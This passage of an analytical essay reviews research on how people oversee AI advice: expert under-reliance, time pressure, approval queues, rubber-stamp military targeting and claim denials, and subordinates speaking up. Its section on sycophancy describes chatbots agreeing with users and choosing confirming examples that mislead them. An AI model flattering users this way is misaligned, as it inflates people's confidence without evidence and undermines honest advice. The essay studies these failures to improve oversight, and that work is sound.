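These explanations predict different behaviour when a chief physician decides a scan is clear and then learns that the AI has flagged it. Rivalry would make her more willing to change her mind than if a colleague had flagged it, while prior commitment would make her resist both about equally. An experiment could settle which is right by giving the same advice to powerful and less powerful people, and telling some in each group that it came from a person and the others that it came from an AI. Ren and Hu didn't do this, but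 research on experts has used half of the design.

### Experts who already have an answer

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants. The true weight was 164. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people.

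People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. In another experiment, participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. They chose before making any forecast, so those who picked themselves were relying on general confidence in their own judgement rather than defending an answer they had already given.

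Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that they gave the advice weights between about .15 and .30. They were just as reluctant to use advice on tasks outside their field, which suggests that they trusted themselves more from habit than from a considered judgement that they knew better.

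Logg and colleagues report that the professionals and the public forecast about equally well when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the public forecast more accurately because they used the advice more.

The loss rests on only three forecasts, one of which nearly had the opposite outcome. The advice gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did on December 29. If the sanctions had come a few days later, the advice would have been very accurate, and everyone who followed it would have scored better. With one outcome per question, the experiment can't show whether the professionals resisted bad advice more than good advice.

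It also isn't direct evidence about power, because the professionals were older than the public sample and almost all men, and Logg and colleagues did not compare senior officials with junior ones. They cite an earlier finding by Jacobson and colleagues that practising attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating a verdict. This is closer to a comparison by seniority, but attorneys also know more than students.

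General practitioners behaved quite differently from the security professionals. Pálfi and colleagues gave 157 British GPs, with 14 years' experience on average, descriptions of 20 imaginary patients and asked, for each description, how many of 100 such patients would have bowel cancer. The GPs then saw an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in GPs' software, and could revise their own. On average, they gave its advice a weight of .54, one of the highest in the research on advice.

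The average combines two opposite reactions. GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure in 27%. In only 12% did they end up near the midpoint between their first estimate and the calculator's. GPs who were more confident in their first estimates changed them less, as See and colleagues also found when they linked power to confidence. Explaining how researchers had built and tested the calculator made no detectable difference.

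A weight of .54 may even have been too low. The GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, although the typical patient's calculated risk was only about 4%. If the GPs' errors were twice as large as the calculator's, the best weight by the formula for combining two estimates would be .8. The GPs would then have relied on the advice too little, even though they followed it more than almost anyone else in this research.

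It is unclear why the GPs listened to the advice and the security professionals didn't. One possible reason is that the GPs were using a tool made for their own work, while the professionals learned only that an unnamed algorithm had produced a number. The GPs may also have lacked confidence in their own estimates, despite their expertise, because they weren't used to putting an exact percentage on a patient's risk. Their large first errors suggest that they had little idea of the right figure.

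Both studies predate the chatbots and agents that professionals now use, but some experts are still reluctant to follow AI advice. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in American medicine, law, journalism and public services, most of whom had at least ten years' experience. The interviewees often put their own expertise ahead of an AI's recommendation. One said that decision-makers treat such recommendations as "just another piece of information" and that personal stories and past experience usually sway them more.

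Some interviewees had reasons for discounting AI advice that a good checker might share. A lawyer with more than twenty years of experience pointed out that a defence attorney can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts that someone will reoffend, but can do very little to challenge a risk score. Refusing to rely on a number that nobody can question differs from vanity, though both can lead people to give advice the same low weight. The interviews were about whether people choose to use AI, so they don't show how often the interviewees rejected correct recommendations or caught wrong ones.

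### Executives and Nvidia's share price

The evidence on business leaders suggests that they rely too much on AI advice. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports an experiment published by *Harvard Business Review* in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed it with peers in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

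Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also gave prices with decimals more often in their second forecasts, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer group did so less often.

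These people held real positions of authority, unlike students who have just played a boss, and they did not dismiss ChatGPT's advice. Çelebi lists several possible reasons. ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed many of them, and because it had no live market data, it probably encouraged them to assume that the price would keep rising. Peers offered differing views and made people afraid of looking naive.

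The finding about accuracy is much weaker than the finding about direction, because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price on the same date. Suppose an executive raises her forecast from $150 to $155 on ChatGPT's advice. The change makes her forecast worse if the price ends at $140 and better if it ends at $165. Over 300 people took part, but their forecasts were all tested against a single outcome, and a stronger month for Nvidia would probably have made ChatGPT look like the better source of advice. An experiment with fifty different companies would have been far more informative.

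Decimals are also a doubtful measure of overconfidence. A chatbot that works from past prices is likely to give figures with cents, and someone who copies one is relying on the AI without necessarily feeling more confident.

The experiment cannot show the effect of seniority, because it had no junior staff for comparison. It also had no group that reconsidered without colleagues or ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the benefit of talking to colleagues from the harm of consulting ChatGPT. Çelebi does not report ChatGPT's own forecasts, so we cannot work out how much weight the executives gave them.

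Managers can also do worse by trusting their own judgment over an AI's. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business describes a tournament in which Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues asked AI models to predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money from crowdfunding. The ventures had launched after the models' training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. The models ranked the ventures more accurately than 346 managers and three investors did. On that task, a manager who overruled the models whenever she disagreed would usually have made the ranking worse.

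Executives who followed ChatGPT's advice on Nvidia and managers who overruled a better model on new ventures would be making opposite mistakes, even if they had the same attitude to AI. The quality of the advice differed, and people can only respond to that difference if they have some way of judging the advice.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Executives increasingly consult AI in conversation, and several of Yu and colleagues' interviewees liked chatbots because they allow back-and-forth discussion. In a conversation, users can reveal what they already think, and chatbots tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This creates a form of over-reliance that the judge-adviser experiment was not designed to detect. When an adviser agrees with the judge's first estimate, the weight on advice is undefined, yet the judge may become much more certain.

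Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that sycophancy can mislead somebody who reasons perfectly well. They adapted a 1960s puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to discover the rule they follow. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two.

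Suppose a user thinks the true rule (any even numbers) and a narrower one (even numbers that rise by two) are equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two. She tells the chatbot her narrow guess, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. That example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so she would calculate that the narrow rule is about 91% likely to be right, and 99% likely after a second such example. Her calculation is correct only if the chatbot picked the examples without regard to her guess. If it had picked sets of even numbers at random, nine times out of ten she would have seen something like 10-4-26 and dropped the narrow rule.

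Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Suppose people state each hypothesis as often as the evidence so far makes it probable, and the chatbot replies with data that fit whatever they stated. Then, on average across all of them,

expected belief in a hypothesis after the reply = belief in it before the reply

The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, while each person becomes surer of the guess she happened to start with.

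They tested this with 557 people, who gave their best guess and their confidence in it over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The instructions to the chatbot varied:

| How the chatbot picked examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
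| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instructions about examples had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples lost a lot of confidence, which was mostly justified because seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule at the end.

Every example that fitted the rule was true, so a user who checked each one would have found nothing to reject. Similarly, an executive who asks a chatbot to find support for her plan could receive only accurate facts and still be badly misled by the selection. However, a number puzzle differs greatly from a business decision, because the participants had no other source of information and nothing to lose.

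On a broader set of decisions, ordinary chatbots did more good than harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much tax somebody owed and how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning.

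Even so, the conversation with the chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without a chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more confident on every kind of task.

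The chatbot's arguments mattered more than its flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the minority of considerations that went against their view, and allowed for the chatbot's tendency to agree. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more agreeable, the share of considerations supporting the person's view rose to 77% and people's views no longer converged, although they did not move further apart than those of people who had decided alone.

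In the number puzzle experiment, the chatbot controlled all the new evidence and chose what fitted the user's guess, while in the decision task experiment it also brought in facts and counterarguments that the user hadn't thought of. So greater confidence after a chat doesn't by itself show harm. It was at least partly justified when people had also become more accurate, and unjustified when they had learned nothing.

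Experiments on opinions give more cause for concern, but mainly about chatbots that researchers made unusually agreeable. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief political conversations with such chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. People also came to rate themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in this research.

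*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) deals with personal conflicts in which most outside observers thought the user was in the wrong. People who read or discussed an agreeable AI's response were more convinced they were in the right than people whose AI sided with the observers. The comparison was between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether using an agreeable AI is worse than using no AI.

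The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, and the researchers did not vary their power. A chief executive may be at greater risk. She is more likely to start with a firm view, and if power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking, an AI that gives her reasons for that view would add to her confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI less than weekly converged less, perhaps because they had not learned to discount its agreement. A senior person whose staff normally use the AI for her could be in the same position. But she may also have heard a lot of flattery in her career and be good at recognising it.

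### Which error each group is prone to

The security professionals are the clearest case of under-reliance, since they gave very little weight to both good and mediocre advice. GPs were more open to a calculator from their own field, but they ignored it completely in more than a quarter of their answers. Their first estimates seem to have been far off, so under-reliance was probably their more common mistake too. If the executives in the Nvidia experiment made a mistake, it was over-reliance, but one month of one share price is not enough evidence to establish that they did.

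The most likely error for people who feel powerful depends on whether they have already formed a view. If they have, and the AI contradicts it, research on human advisers suggests they will hold on to their own answer too firmly, unless they find a machine easier to listen to because they don't see it as a rival. If they have no view yet, Ren and Hu's results suggest they will be at least as willing as others to accept the AI's advice. If the AI agrees with them, they may become more certain without having checked anything.

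One approver could make all of these errors. For example, a chief physician reviewing an AI's treatment plans might reject a correct plan for a disease she has treated for twenty years because it departs from her usual practice. She might then approve a wrong plan for a rare condition because she has no opinion of her own to compare it with, and another wrong plan because it repeats a mistake she would have made herself.

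This pattern is an inference from separate experiments, none of which gave senior and junior people the same mix of right and wrong AI outputs. A hospital could test it with its own records. If the pattern holds, senior doctors should differ from junior ones mainly when they wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and much less when they saw the AI's first. If senior doctors are better at catching wrong outputs in both situations, their expertise is outweighing any effect power has on their judgement.

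## Time pressure and the number of approvals

A chief physician who would catch a faulty treatment plan in ten minutes may miss it if she has only one minute. The experiments on power and advice did not vary how long people had to decide. Senior approvers often work to deadlines, so time pressure may cause some of the failures that appear to come from their rank.

### How a deadline changes checking

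People with less time look at less evidence. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants could see most of each image only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. Some participants had five seconds per bag and others had ten. For half of the bags, an automated aid first indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

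Participants with ten seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, and those with five seconds judged 83.7% correctly. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, on a measure closely related to d′. If two approvers with these scores each wrongly rejected 10% of an AI's correct outputs, then by the formula for d′ the first would catch about 94 of every 100 wrong outputs and the second about 75. Halving the time thus changed people's performance from something like Checker A's to something like Checker D's. Nobody has yet shown that power causes such a change.

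Hurried participants also needed more evidence before they reported a threat, so they missed more weapons. The task's rules may have contributed, because late answers counted as "no threat". Many approval procedures also have a default for when nobody responds in time. A deadline will let errors through if recommendations take effect unless somebody objects, but it will mostly cause delays if they lapse without a signature.

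Under the shorter deadline, people moved the window about 30% faster but still searched less of the safe bags. They also relied more on their expectations of where a weapon would be. Rieger and colleagues had placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, and with ten seconds the difference disappeared. If approvers behave the same way, those in a hurry will still find the usual errors but miss the unusual ones.

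Verification is probably the first thing an approver gives up when she is short of time. She can doubt a recommendation in a second, but she may need twenty minutes to find the original record and compare the two, and nobody will notice if she doesn't. Rieger and Manzey found something similar in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, where participants looked for target letters in simulated medical images. Participants searched less when they were short of time, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking it.

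### Deadlines, queues and fatigue

An approver can be under pressure even if nobody limits her time per item. Suppose she takes ten minutes on average to check an assessment, so she can decide six an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where assessments arrive at random and the checking times vary widely around their average,

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (decisions possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

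If overseers can check an average of six assessments per hour and four arrive per hour, each assessment takes half an hour on average, including the wait. If AI helps the analysts produce five and a half per hour, that average rises to two hours, and at six or more the backlog grows without limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) examines this kind of problem, in which speeding up individual tasks slows down the whole workflow.

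The approver in this example could cut the delay from two hours to half an hour by spending eight minutes on each assessment instead of ten. Everyone waiting for her would notice the shorter wait, but the errors she would have caught in those two minutes might not appear for months. A queue can therefore make people check less even if they have been told to take as long as they need.

Fatigue can impair approvers even when they have plenty of time and no other requests waiting. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people who had missed a night's sleep took more advice than rested people, and that the increase was larger when the adviser was only moderately competent. More time may therefore not help a tired approver much.

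Real decisions often combine these pressures. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved. Ramos was tired and in danger, but all his sources agreed, so rest or more time might not have changed his decision. He thinks a system that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed it.

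Receiving many recommendations can also make people less willing to consider them. In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-described experts accepted less and less of an AI's good financial advice. The researchers tested whether withholding advice on some decisions could prevent this. Doing so raised later acceptance by about 19 percentage points more among these experts than among other participants. But during the four decisions in which the AI sometimes withheld advice, people's final answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always received it.

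Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with their own judgement. Irritation at being contradicted seems less likely to be the cause, because the experts who had disagreed with the AI more often did not lose interest faster. The paper also cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found this effort so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's findings. A heavy load of recommendations may therefore lead a senior person who trusts her own judgement to rely on the AI too little, unless she has to sign each recommendation and signing is easier than objecting.

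### Deadlines when an AI gives advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether time pressure makes people accept more bad AI advice. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each patient, they worked through a list of rules to find the best of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70.

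In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw a timer recommending at most 60 seconds per patient, and others saw no timer. Over-reliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was wrong or second-best.

| Help from the AI | Score without timer | Score with timer | Over-reliance without timer | Over-reliance with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice before the person answered | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
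| Advice after the person answered | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer made people much more likely to follow it when it was wrong or second-best. But their scores hardly fell, while people without an AI did far worse. The AI was right often enough that following it lowered scores less than hurrying through the puzzle alone. Counting second-best advice also exaggerates the harm, because a second-best medicine would still have treated the patient.

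In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 people, the timer did not clearly increase over-reliance. Each participant worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without the timer. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .13). One reason may be that people who had worked under the timer kept working fast after it disappeared. Approvers who speed up during a crisis could likewise keep working fast in the quieter weeks that follow.

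People who followed the AI's bad advice most often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Even under the timer, the half of the participants who over-relied less did better than either the AI alone or people without it. Swaroop and colleagues could not reliably predict from personality questionnaires who would over-rely less. An organisation would probably learn more from a trial than from a CV about whether an approver can resist bad advice in a hurry.

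It also matters whether advice comes before or after a person's own inspection. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage. When an automated aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only those who worked without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

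Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have. They would then accept the AI's answer if they saw it first, but might keep their own if they had already made a diagnosis. If so, time pressure would strengthen the pattern suggested for senior approvers, who seem likely to resist AI advice when they have a view and to accept it when they don't.

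In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task closer to formal approval. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Those with less time used the advice less accurately. More information about the system's reasoning improved their decisions but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline. A better briefing may therefore not make up for a short deadline, because the approver needs time to read it.

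### When it is sensible to follow the AI

If an AI is more accurate than a hurried person, accepting more of its advice can be the right response to a deadline. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this.

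Their first answers were right 65.3% of the time and their final answers 78.9%. Time pressure made people change their minds more often, in 17.7% of cases after viewing the photographs for two seconds compared with 14.8% after ten. The system also improved their accuracy more when they had seen the photographs only briefly. But they were still too reluctant to follow a system they knew to be good, and would have done far better by always accepting its decision, however long they had looked.

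Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but found no statistically significant increase. When the system was wrong, its decision reduced people's accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. This difference fits their prediction, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a precise estimate. An earlier experiment by the same team also found no significant effects of time pressure, possibly because the faces were too easy to match.

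Participants could no longer see the photographs when the system's decision appeared, so they could compare it only with their first impression. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of cases if they had guessed and in 6.7% if they had been certain. If power makes people more certain, it should reduce this kind of over-reliance, but it would also make them keep more of their own mistakes.

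Time pressure did not increase reliance in the luggage experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey. They suggest that earlier researchers who found an increase had used much shorter deadlines or better aids. Their aid scored 2.59 on a measure of telling dangerous bags from safe ones, while participants scored 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. By that measure, participants with five seconds would have done better by relying on the aid more. With the simulated medical images, the highly reliable aid did cancel the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid alone.

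A queue can have much the same effect as a deadline. In *Algorithm Reliance* (2026), Snyder, Keppler and Leider had people recommend jokes to simulated customers with an algorithm's help. Each customer had rated four jokes, and the participant chose one of eight others to recommend. The busy version had five five-minute rounds, and a new customer joined the line every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more if customers liked the joke and did not have to wait long. University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

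People followed the algorithm more when the line was busy and when the algorithm was good. People with the good algorithm recommended better jokes than people without one, while those with the worse algorithm recommended slightly worse jokes. People with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the line was busy and the algorithm was good. Under those conditions, they increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default in later rounds. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the research, suggests that a busy line also gives people more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it.

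This growing trust is easier to defend because participants could see how much each customer had enjoyed the joke, which gave them some evidence of how good the algorithm was. An executive who approves fifty risk assessments may not learn for years whether any of them was wrong. She could grow just as used to accepting them without any such evidence.

### A thousand targets in a day

Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, and that the Maven system made this possible. One person approving all 1,000 in a day without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. If checking a target properly took fifteen minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours, so finishing within a day would require more than ten people working around the clock.

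These figures show only that a single approver could not have carefully and independently checked all the targets on the day itself. They do not show how long anyone spent checking, because planners may have approved many targets long before the war began, and several officers may have shared the work. Commanders who want both speed and careful checking need more approvers, more preparation, or a way to decide which targets most need attention.

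The last option depends on knowing which targets need more time. If one person spent five seconds on each of 900 routine targets, she would have almost fourteen minutes for each of the other 100. The girls' school in Minab was one of the targets struck that day, and if old records made it look like an ordinary military building, it might have been among the 900.

Maven's part in that strike remains in question. More time would have helped only if the approver had used it to compare the record with recent images or another source. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That change addresses the old data more directly than a longer look at the same screen would. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over military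 decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing an AI's targets comes from Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender marked men as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told the outlet that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Keating repeats the outlet's description of staff as a "rubber stamp" and its report that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

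A check of this kind can find a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a civilian man with a militant's name, however carefully the officer looks. If the system wrongly identified 100 of 1,000 marked people, and nearly all of those 100 were men, the check would miss nearly all the errors. +972 also reported that the army did not require officers to examine why the system had chosen somebody, so the check may have been short because of policy as much as haste.

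The account is based on interviews with unnamed officers, not on measurements of how long approvals took. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently. If accurate, the account shows that some people approved targets with very little verification. It doesn't compare officers of different ranks, or these officers with others who had more time.

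### Claims and permission requests

A company can produce the same result without a deadline by making approval very easy. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and treatments that did not match its list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents ProPublica obtained.

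That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute for each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors were not judging individual cases. It does not show how many refusals were wrong, because the algorithm might have been right about most of them. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine care, and that it did not deny anybody care because it took place after treatment.

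The Cigna doctors had medical expertise and the formal authority to overrule the algorithm, two qualities that organisations look for in a senior approver, but neither could help without time to open the file. An attentive junior employee who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would have done no better, so the case is stronger evidence about how the work was designed than about the doctors' character.

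Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, frequently ask users to approve small actions such as editing a file, installing a program or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many.

Neither an approval rate nor a count of rejections shows how well people are checking. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and two users each approve 93%. A careful user might reject 95 of the harmful requests and 605 of the harmless ones. A careless user who rejects requests at random would stop about 7 harmful requests and 693 harmless ones.

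Experienced users also seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This way of checking saves attention when a mistake is easy to undo, but it would be little use for an action that can't be undone, such as a missile strike.

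### Are senior approvers just busier?

When several people's work goes to one senior approver, she has less time for each item than they do, and even less if they start working faster. Suppose eight analysts each spend an hour on an assessment and one director approves all eight. She has seven and a half minutes for each. If AI lets every analyst finish three an hour, the analysts still have twenty minutes per assessment, but she has only two and a half.

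But senior people also have more control over their time. A director can postpone a decision, cancel a meeting or ask a deputy to do the first check, while a junior claims reviewer with a daily quota may not be able to do any of these. None of the experiments on deadlines compared people of different ranks, so they can't show whether senior people cope with time pressure better or worse than junior people. Expertise could help, because an experienced radiologist may see in ten seconds what a trainee needs five minutes to find.

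Time pressure can't easily explain why power reduced the use of advice in the laboratory. In the priming experiments, powerful and powerless participants did the same task, so neither group was busier.

In a real organisation, the effects of hurry and power are much harder to separate. A chief physician who has made her own diagnosis may dismiss an AI's correct objection because she feels sure of herself, or because her next patient is waiting. If she sees the AI's answer before making her own diagnosis, hurry may lead her to accept it, while confidence may lead her to question it.

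To separate the effects of power and time pressure, a hospital should assign the time doctors have for each case. Comparing senior and junior doctors who happened to spend the same time could mislead, because people partly choose how long they spend. If power makes a doctor too sure of herself, she may sign after one minute when she could have taken five, and comparing her only with juniors who also took one minute would hide part of the effect of power. The hospital should give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, with a short limit for some and a long one for others, and record how much of the long limit each doctor used. If the senior doctors checked as well as the juniors under equal limits, their ordinary workload would be the more likely cause of their errors. If they still missed more, and stopped early when they had time left, the hospital would have a reason to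 suspect overconfidence.

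## What subordinates tell the person in charge

If a chief physician signs too soon, a junior doctor who has spotted the problem may still point it out. The case against relying on a senior approver depends on this happening rarely. It could be rare because juniors notice errors but keep quiet, or because doubts are dropped from documents as they pass up the hierarchy. In the second case, even a junior who is willing to speak up may have nothing to report.

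### Captains, first officers and accidents

The best-known evidence on subordinates' silence comes from airlines. The captain and first officer usually take turns flying. Whoever isn't flying monitors the other and should challenge mistakes, but the captain stays in command. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the actions of a US airline crew played a part. The captain was flying in 30 of them. In 31, a crew member who should have been monitoring failed to notice or challenge an error.

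If captains flew half of all flights and were as safe as first officers, they would be at the controls in 30 or more of 37 accidents by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. But captains may take the harder flights. Suppose one flight in ten is difficult, captains fly all of those, and the two pilots share the rest equally. Difficult flights would then have to be about 15 times as dangerous as the others to produce the Board's figure. A storm or a failing engine might make a flight that much more dangerous, so the figure doesn't prove that having the captain at the controls increases the risk.

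The 31 failures of monitoring have a different weakness. If a first officer catches the captain's mistake, there is usually no accident to investigate. If first officers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors and the hundredth caused a crash, investigators would still find failed monitoring in every crash. The Board also put failing to notice an error in the same category as noticing it and saying nothing, so the total doesn't show how often first officers stayed silent.

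*Who Is Flying This Plane Anyway?* (Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues, 1999) followed up the Board's finding using several hundred reports of less serious incidents. Captains were more likely to lose track of the situation when they were flying than when the first officer was, possibly because flying takes up attention they need for running the flight as a whole. That would explain some of the accidents without assuming that first officers were too timid to speak up.

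This evidence is more encouraging for a senior approver than it first looks. The safer arrangement seems to be the one in which the junior person does the work and the senior person watches, ready to step in and free to speak. An executive reviewing what analysts and an AI have produced is much like a captain who is monitoring. When the plan becomes her own, she is more like a captain who is flying. For example, a commander who has told his staff which building he wants to hit depends on them to challenge him.

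### Trainees who see a senior doctor's mistake

Unlike accident reports, simulations let researchers present every participant with the same error and count how many object. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues asked 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation. The surgeon followed a script that either encouraged students to speak up or discouraged them, and then made a mistake. Of the 28 students with the encouraging surgeon, 23 spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 with the discouraging one.

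The surgeon outranked the students equally in both groups, so rank alone did not determine whether they spoke up. His manner made a large difference, even though they had known him only briefly. The experiment had no group with a surgeon whose manner was ordinary, so it can't show whether the rate in most operating theatres is closer to 23 in 28 or to 8 in 27.

The study also counted only objections to a wrong decision. The encouraged students might have questioned correct decisions more often too, in which case the surgeon had made them more willing to speak up without improving their judgement. That is probably still worthwhile in an operating theatre, where a needless question takes only seconds. But a headquarters that receives hundreds of needless questions a day might stop answering them.

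Other researchers have tried to teach people to speak up. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists to raise a concern a second time if the first attempt gets no satisfactory answer, a rule borrowed from aviation. In a later simulation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly, though some of the gain may have come from practice. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised test of a short workshop for practising anaesthetists and found no clear effect. Perhaps habits are harder to change after training, or perhaps much of the silence is due to the surgeon's behaviour, which a workshop for anaesthetists can't change.

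### Leaders who talk more

A leader can also silence people without discouraging them, by talking for most of the available time. Tost and colleagues (2013), who include Gino, whose other work Harvard has faulted, report three experiments in which some leaders wrote about having power before working with a team. In the first, students took roles on a simulated Everest expedition. In the second, teams of three solved a murder mystery. In the third, teams of four chose a company's chief financial officer.

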